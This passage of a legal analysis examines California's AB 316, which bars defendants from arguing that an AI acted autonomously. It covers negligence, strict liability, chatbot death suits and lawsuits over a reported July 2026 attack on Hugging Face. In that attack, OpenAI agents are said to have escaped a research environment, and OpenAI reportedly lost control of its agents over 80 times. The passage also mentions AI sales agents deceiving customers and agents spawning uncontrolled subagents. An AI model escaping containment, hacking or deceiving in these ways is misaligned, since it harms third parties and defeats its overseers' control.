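Lior (2024) writes in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. AB 316 does not stop them from saying this, because not knowing how software reached a decision is different from claiming that the software acted autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove that someone was careless.

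"Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," Anat Lior said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, even if no one can explain why the system did it.

Ramakrishnan would turn this idea into a general rule that lets a jury find negligence when a model clearly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide, without further proof of what the developer did wrong. Tort law has long allowed similar inferences under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

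These plaintiffs could often find evidence of carelessness anyway, but searching for it takes time and money and lowers the settlement they can expect. Under the rule, however, plaintiffs need less evidence, so they have less reason to expose how a company made its safety decisions. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback, partly because the first suits against OpenAI already contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

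This rule could help the pedestrian hit by XYZ's car more than AB 316 would. A car that accelerates toward a closed road has plainly malfunctioned, so the case could reach the jury even if no one could interpret XYZ's testing records.

### Torts that require intent

Suppose a company's AI sales agent lies to a customer to close a sale. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and the company had none. A negligence claim may also fail, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The company was careless and the customer lost money, yet neither tort provides a remedy, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem." AB 316 does not provide one either, since the company can deny its own intent without mentioning the AI's autonomy.

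In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents that act for the people who design and use them. They argue that courts should judge those people by objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of asking whether the AI had a guilty state of mind.

Ramakrishnan disagrees about intent, arguing that an AI agent that takes steps toward a goal has an intention in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. The practical disagreement is smaller, since Ramakrishnan also wants to rely on negligence. Under this proposal, developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The deceived customer could then sue the company for negligence.

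Lior and others have proposed extending vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' torts, to AI. But vicarious liability covers only acts within the scope of the job, so it probably wouldn't apply if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation. The rule also fits poorly when a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

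### Systems with several owners, or none

One AI agent may involve a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized the agent and a user who gave it a task. Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. AB 316 doesn't assign responsibility that way. It prevents all of these parties from blaming the AI, which helps the plaintiff a little, but they can still blame one another.

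The effect on small deployers is debatable. A restaurant that uses an AI booking agent loses the autonomy defense, as does the laboratory that built the model, but the restaurant is far less likely to discover a flaw. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear these risks. In California, the restaurant can still argue that it acted reasonably or that the developer was at fault. Baker Botts advises companies to check whether their contracts require the vendor to cover AI-related claims.

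Some systems may have no identifiable owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a classification that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center borrowed from medieval English animal law. It sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. A city government's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, and a system that drives a car or prioritizes emergency patients is a pit bull. Freely copied open-source models are foxes, which the law mostly tolerates. Wolves are dangerous systems beyond anyone's control, such as a future network of agents that earns money and creates more agents.

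AB 316 works reasonably well when there is an identifiable person or company to sue for harm caused by an AI. It can do little when there is no defendant, because it works by banning a defense. Farrar's article presents the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one version of this problem, but that incident had an obvious company to sue. A more worrying case is Weinstock's example of an agent that divides its work among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct which decision caused the harm.

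### Harm despite reasonable care

The view that general principles suffice is hardest to defend when an accident happens without anyone being careless, such as a crash after XYZ had tested its software properly. XYZ could win a negligence case over that crash without the autonomy defense. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will go rogue and hurt someone.

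Easterbrook's principle does not answer that question, because tort law has more than one general principle. Under negligence law, people harmed by someone who took reasonable care normally get no compensation. But the law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which lets victims collect even if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. A judge who relied only on established principles would still have to decide whether negligence or strict liability should apply to releasing an advanced AI system.

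Weil favors strict liability for some AI harms. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that some AI failures come from emergent behavior that science cannot yet predict or prevent, so there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". His October 2026 article for Just Security, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. Elsewhere he has also proposed larger punitive damages. Keith Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* also favors strict liability.

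Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates the reach of negligence law, because releasing a model can itself be negligent if its remaining risks are too large, even when no further precaution was available. Courts rarely ask whether a driver should have made a trip, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but it has not accepted the release of AI systems that might behave dangerously in ways their makers cannot predict.

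This is a good reply, and it makes the gap smaller than Weil suggests, but it doesn't close it. Releasing some AI systems will be reasonable because their benefits are large, and some of those systems will still injure people. A jury that agreed with the company about the benefits would have to award the injured person nothing.

The main argument against making the company pay in those cases is that it would discourage innovation. A developer under strict liability would pay for the harm its model caused but collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft would encourage it to limit what the model teaches everyone. Weil responds that the government should subsidize the beneficial activities. But a general subsidy would not remove the developer's reason to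 withhold a particular risky but useful capability, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature could design one precise enough to do so.

Weil would apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, so his proposal need not cover coding lessons. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing a new pathogen might qualify but sees no clear line for a capability like finding software flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. Courts tend to exempt activities that have become common from strict liability, and they have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they considered AI socially useful. A legislature could override those doctrines, but AB 316 does not.

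Other objections concern who would bear the cost. Kevin Frazier believes that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, an argument Weil (2025) sets out to rebut in *The Case for AI Liability*. Mark Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. If it greatly raises what they pay to insure against injury, the added cost may outweigh the gain in safety.

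These are mostly predictions. Ramakrishnan's best evidence is the vaccine industry, where research flourished and prices partly stabilized after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits. But Congress also gave injured patients a no-fault compensation program, so the example supports replacing lawsuits with another source of payment more than leaving victims with nothing. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses such a program for AI agents, along with immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices.

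### Companies that cannot pay

Even a plaintiff who wins on every claim may collect little if the damages exceed the company's assets. AB 316 does not address this problem, and strict liability may not help either, because once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs it nothing more. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives in such cases, because a careful company can hope to escape liability altogether.

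His numerical example only partly supports this. A developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programs to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage. The table assumes that the developer considers only its average cost and loses all its assets if a court holds it liable.

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's average cost if liable | Average harm to the public |
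|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic program, which costs it $60 million on average. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer adopts it for $50 million and escapes liability. But a court weighing costs and benefits would require the comprehensive program, because another $150 million prevents an additional $800 million of harm on average. The developer would then do better keeping the basic program and risking bankruptcy. So negligence improves on strict liability here only if courts require less care than the danger justifies. Real companies also worry about their reputations, which would make both rules work somewhat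 better than these figures suggest.

Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers are willing to cover. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report that Weil co-wrote, recommends such insurance for certain uses of AI and proposes larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers will not cover. Weil suggests in *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, imposing punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, while the company still has money to pay.

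Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule is enough on its own. The threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that the public depends on them to find. He therefore wants the government or independent experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are doing this work.

### The European route

The European Union has tried to make cases easier for plaintiffs to win, instead of banning a particular defense. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped plaintiffs obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software and AI as products subject to strict liability if defective, and which member states must implement by December 9, 2026, as *Legal framework for AI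 agent liability remains undefined* notes. The directive settles whether an AI system is a product, a question that AB 316 leaves to California's courts. Because manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were careful, they also have little to gain from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The injured person must still show a defect, however, so the directive does not cover every harm that an AI system causes despite reasonable care.

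## What the law is expected to change in lawsuits

One prediction is that AB 316 will change little, because no defendant seems to have won with the autonomy defense. But the Office of Senate Floor Analyses also reported a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that banning the defense might help plaintiffs win and encourage them to file suits they otherwise wouldn't.

The committee did not estimate the total cost because it couldn't know how many suits would follow. It put the cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, so a ten-day trial would cost the courts about $105,000. California does not fund its courts according to their workload, so extra cases could delay others. The committee also said that public agencies that use AI might pay more for liability insurance.

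The two predictions are compatible if defendants would have raised the defense often but seldom won with it. Suppose a plaintiff has a $1 million claim and a 40 percent chance of winning, and the autonomy defense would turn one in twenty of those wins into a loss. Banning the defense raises the average value of the claim from $380,000 to $400,000 and saves the cost of arguing against it. That would persuade a lawyer to take the case only if the lawyer was already close to taking it. Court time per case might even fall, because a judge could strike the defense early instead of hearing experts on it.

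### What lawyers advise

Baker Botts calls the defense "always legally questionable". It recommends that companies keep records to support their remaining arguments, which would have been good advice before 2026 too. These records are test results, system performance logs, evidence that people oversaw high-stakes decisions, and a history of model updates.

Records can also help the plaintiff. If XYZ Corp.'s files showed that an engineer had reported trouble in construction zones and a manager had released the software anyway, the injured pedestrian's lawyer would need little other evidence. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the jury consultant Jorge Monroy warns that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. If they do, the right to dispute foreseeability, which subdivision (c) preserves, may help defendants less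 at trial than the statute's text suggests.

Human oversight helps a defendant only if the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the system. SB 947, which the Legislature passed in 2026, would require some oversight in employment. It would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and employers that relied mainly on one would need a human to corroborate the result. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed SB 947 among the bills awaiting Governor Newsom's decision in mid-September.

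Businesses that buy AI can ask the vendor for an indemnity, a promise to repay what the buyer has to pay an injured person. How much the buyer recovers depends on the limits in the contract and the vendor's finances. If the taxi company owed the pedestrian $210,000 and its contract capped XYZ's liability at $40,000, the taxi company would have to cover the other $170,000. If XYZ were bankrupt, the taxi company might have to cover the full amount.

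Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in November 2026 that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But for ordinary accidents, such as car crashes, insurance should work about as well as it did before AB 316.

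An employer's liability for discrimination that resulted from an AI tool comes from discrimination law, not AB 316, and the employee still has to prove the claim. *Defendant in a Civil Lawsuit Cannot Shift Liability to AI*, by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore (2025), overstates AB 316's effect when it tells public employers that they may "therefore" be liable for such discrimination. California also allows damages suits against public bodies only where a statute permits them, and subdivision (c) of AB 316 leaves their existing immunities in place.

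### The chatbot death suits

So far, the best evidence of what AI companies argue comes from suits over the deaths of chatbot users. The Florida case against Character.AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old who died in 2024. In California, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died in April 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions. OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025.

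| Defense | Company and case | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot did not cause the death | OpenAI, *Raine* | None; subdivision (c) preserves evidence on causation |
| The user misused the chatbot and broke the terms of use | OpenAI, *Raine* | None; this blames the user |
| The use was unforeseeable | OpenAI, *Raine* | None, as long as the argument concerns the user's conduct |
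| Section 230 shields the company | OpenAI, *Raine* | None; a state cannot repeal a federal immunity |
| The First Amendment protects chatbot output | Character.AI, *Garcia* | None |
| The chatbot is a service, not a product | Character.AI, *Garcia* | None |

The section would not have removed any of these defenses, though it comes closest to barring the one about unforeseeable use. OpenAI may argue that nobody could have expected a user to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. If it argued instead that ChatGPT had unexpectedly ignored those safeguards on its own, that argument would be close to the autonomy defense that the section bars.

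A company already has good reason not to argue that its product ignored its own safety measures. The Raines claim that ChatGPT was defective, and this argument from OpenAI would help them prove it. In a product case, the defense helps the plaintiff more than the company, which may explain why legislative staff found so few examples of it.

The family in *Garcia* also did not need a law like AB 316 to continue its lawsuit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also let the product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered their defenses.

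Section 1714.46 probably doesn't apply to *Raine*, because Adam Raine died more than eight months before it took effect. But in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court coordinated *Raine* with other suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. If any of the coordinated cases involves harm from 2026, an early ruling on the section could influence the rest.

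The number of suits is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more complaints around the same time. The eight attorneys general represent states other than California, from Arizona to West Virginia, and many of their accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, so this growth is not evidence that the Appropriations Committee was right about AB 316.

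### The Hugging Face attack and LASST's suit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The agents were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 over AI agents' breach of Hugging Face. In its complaint, LASST relies on section 1714.46 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the AI. This appears to be the first prominent suit to use the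 section.

LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which requires that a defendant "knowingly" access a computer without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness. Section 1714.46 doesn't stop OpenAI from denying that any employee knew, because that denial doesn't use the agents' autonomy as an excuse. The court would then have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts as the company's, which the section doesn't address either.

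The other problem is whether LASST was harmed. It sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices but requires private plaintiffs to show an injury of their own. The group says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. That could be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 ruling on the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna. But the harm is hard to attribute to AI, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and LASST chose to respond. OpenAI might argue that the AI caused no "harm to the plaintiff", so the bar doesn't apply.

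Hugging Face would fit the statute's wording much better as a plaintiff, but it has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *Wired* that this was why his group did. LASST is not seeking damages but wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through agents. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) also reports part of that phrase.

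### People v. OpenAI

The closest thing to a major test of the law is the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about the safety of its testing. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

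The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* anticipates an attempt to blame the agents. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and good at hacking, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI then allegedly ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

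The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents help the state more if OpenAI knew about them before July, because they would have made the attack on Hugging Face easier to foresee. Incidents it discovered later still show that the danger was real and support an injunction, but they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have expected. The state accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details about all the incidents it knows of, so the state may need the lawsuit to find out when OpenAI learned of each one.

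Other plaintiffs emphasize the AI's autonomy. Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law, with Whitmer among their lawyers. In their complaint, they describe agents "acting without human control" and argue that the companies have no reliable way to prevent harm. Section 1714.46 restricts only what defendants may argue, so plaintiffs can still present an AI's autonomy as evidence of danger even though the company can't use it as an excuse.

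The state lists its legal grounds on the first page of its complaint: the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a nuisance. Section 1714.46 isn't among them, which means little because that section bars a defense and doesn't give anyone a right to sue. The state could invoke it later if OpenAI blamed its AI agents.

It is less clear whether the section would then apply. It covers AI "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the People of the State of California. The state has a good argument that its nuisance claim fits those words, because a public nuisance harms the public and the People are suing on the public's behalf. The unfair-competition claim is harder, because the attorney general can bring it without showing that the state suffered any injury. Its main allegation also concerns misleading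 statements made by OpenAI itself. A judge who read the words strictly could apply the bar to the nuisance claim but not to the unfair-competition claim.

OpenAI would gain little from winning that point, because the state is suing over the company's own decisions about safeguards, monitoring and public statements. By arguing that its agents acted on their own, OpenAI would concede the loss of control at the center of the case. The state generally doesn't have to prove intent under the Unfair Competition Law, but nuisance may be harder to prove. When a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against lead paint companies in 2017, it required proof that they had promoted the paint while knowing of the hazard. That is probably why Bonta stresses OpenAI's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks in the complaint. OpenAI can dispute what it knew without relying on the autonomy defense.

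In the complaint, the state argues that California's existing prohibitions on harming and deceiving the public apply to OpenAI's technology, even if that technology is new (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). This is close to Easterbrook's view that general principles are enough, and it leaves AB 316 with at most a supporting role.

According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI said publicly that it was working to address misaligned model activity and that the suit targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab". It also complained that the state had singled it out. OpenAI did not blame the agents in these remarks. Its claim about other labs could hurt its case on foreseeability, since a lab ought to expect a problem that every major lab faces. But the claim might also help the company argue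 that its precautions were normal for the industry.

### No rulings yet, and few similar laws

No court appears to have applied section 1714.46 in a ruling. The section has been in force for only eleven months, and the presumption against applying new statutes to earlier events excludes many of the pending cases. The Legislature doesn't appear to have amended the section in 2026, since FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still has the text that took effect on January 1.

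No other state appears to have enacted a direct copy, but Utah adopted a narrower version first. Under its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a business accused of violating the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. Utah's rule covers the consumer statutes that a state agency enforces, whereas California's applies in any civil action. Unlike California's, Utah's wording doesn't depend on harm to a plaintiff, so it would have better suited a state enforcement action like Bonta's.

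Utah and Idaho have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent a company from blaming an AI as a separate legal person, but they don't clearly stop the company from arguing that the AI's behavior was a superseding cause. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, emphasizes intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts.

### Congress and the White House

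The Trump administration has argued that liability works better than new rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that existing law was adequate for this. For instance, the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

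On September 30, several U.S. senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This resembles a negligence standard, so a developer could still argue that its limits were reasonable. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

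A ban on the autonomy defense would still serve a purpose under either proposal. Section 1714.46 is state law, and federal law normally decides which defenses a company can raise against a federal claim. If Congress created a new right to sue without including a sentence like Utah's to bar the defense, a developer could try arguing that its agent's decision broke the chain of causation, even in a federal court in California.

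Congress could also override the California law. In 2025, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so section 1714.46 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

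Section 1714.46 could be more vulnerable to preemption than the rest of California tort law because it applies only to AI. The House moratorium made an exception for generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and ordinary negligence law fits that description. A similar federal law could therefore preempt the section but leave negligence claims in place. Defendants could then raise the autonomy defense again, and courts would have to decide whether it had ever been valid. A broader law that also blocked negligence and product liability claims would hurt plaintiffs far more, and it would be hard to reconcile with the administration's argument that lawsuits can take the place of rules.
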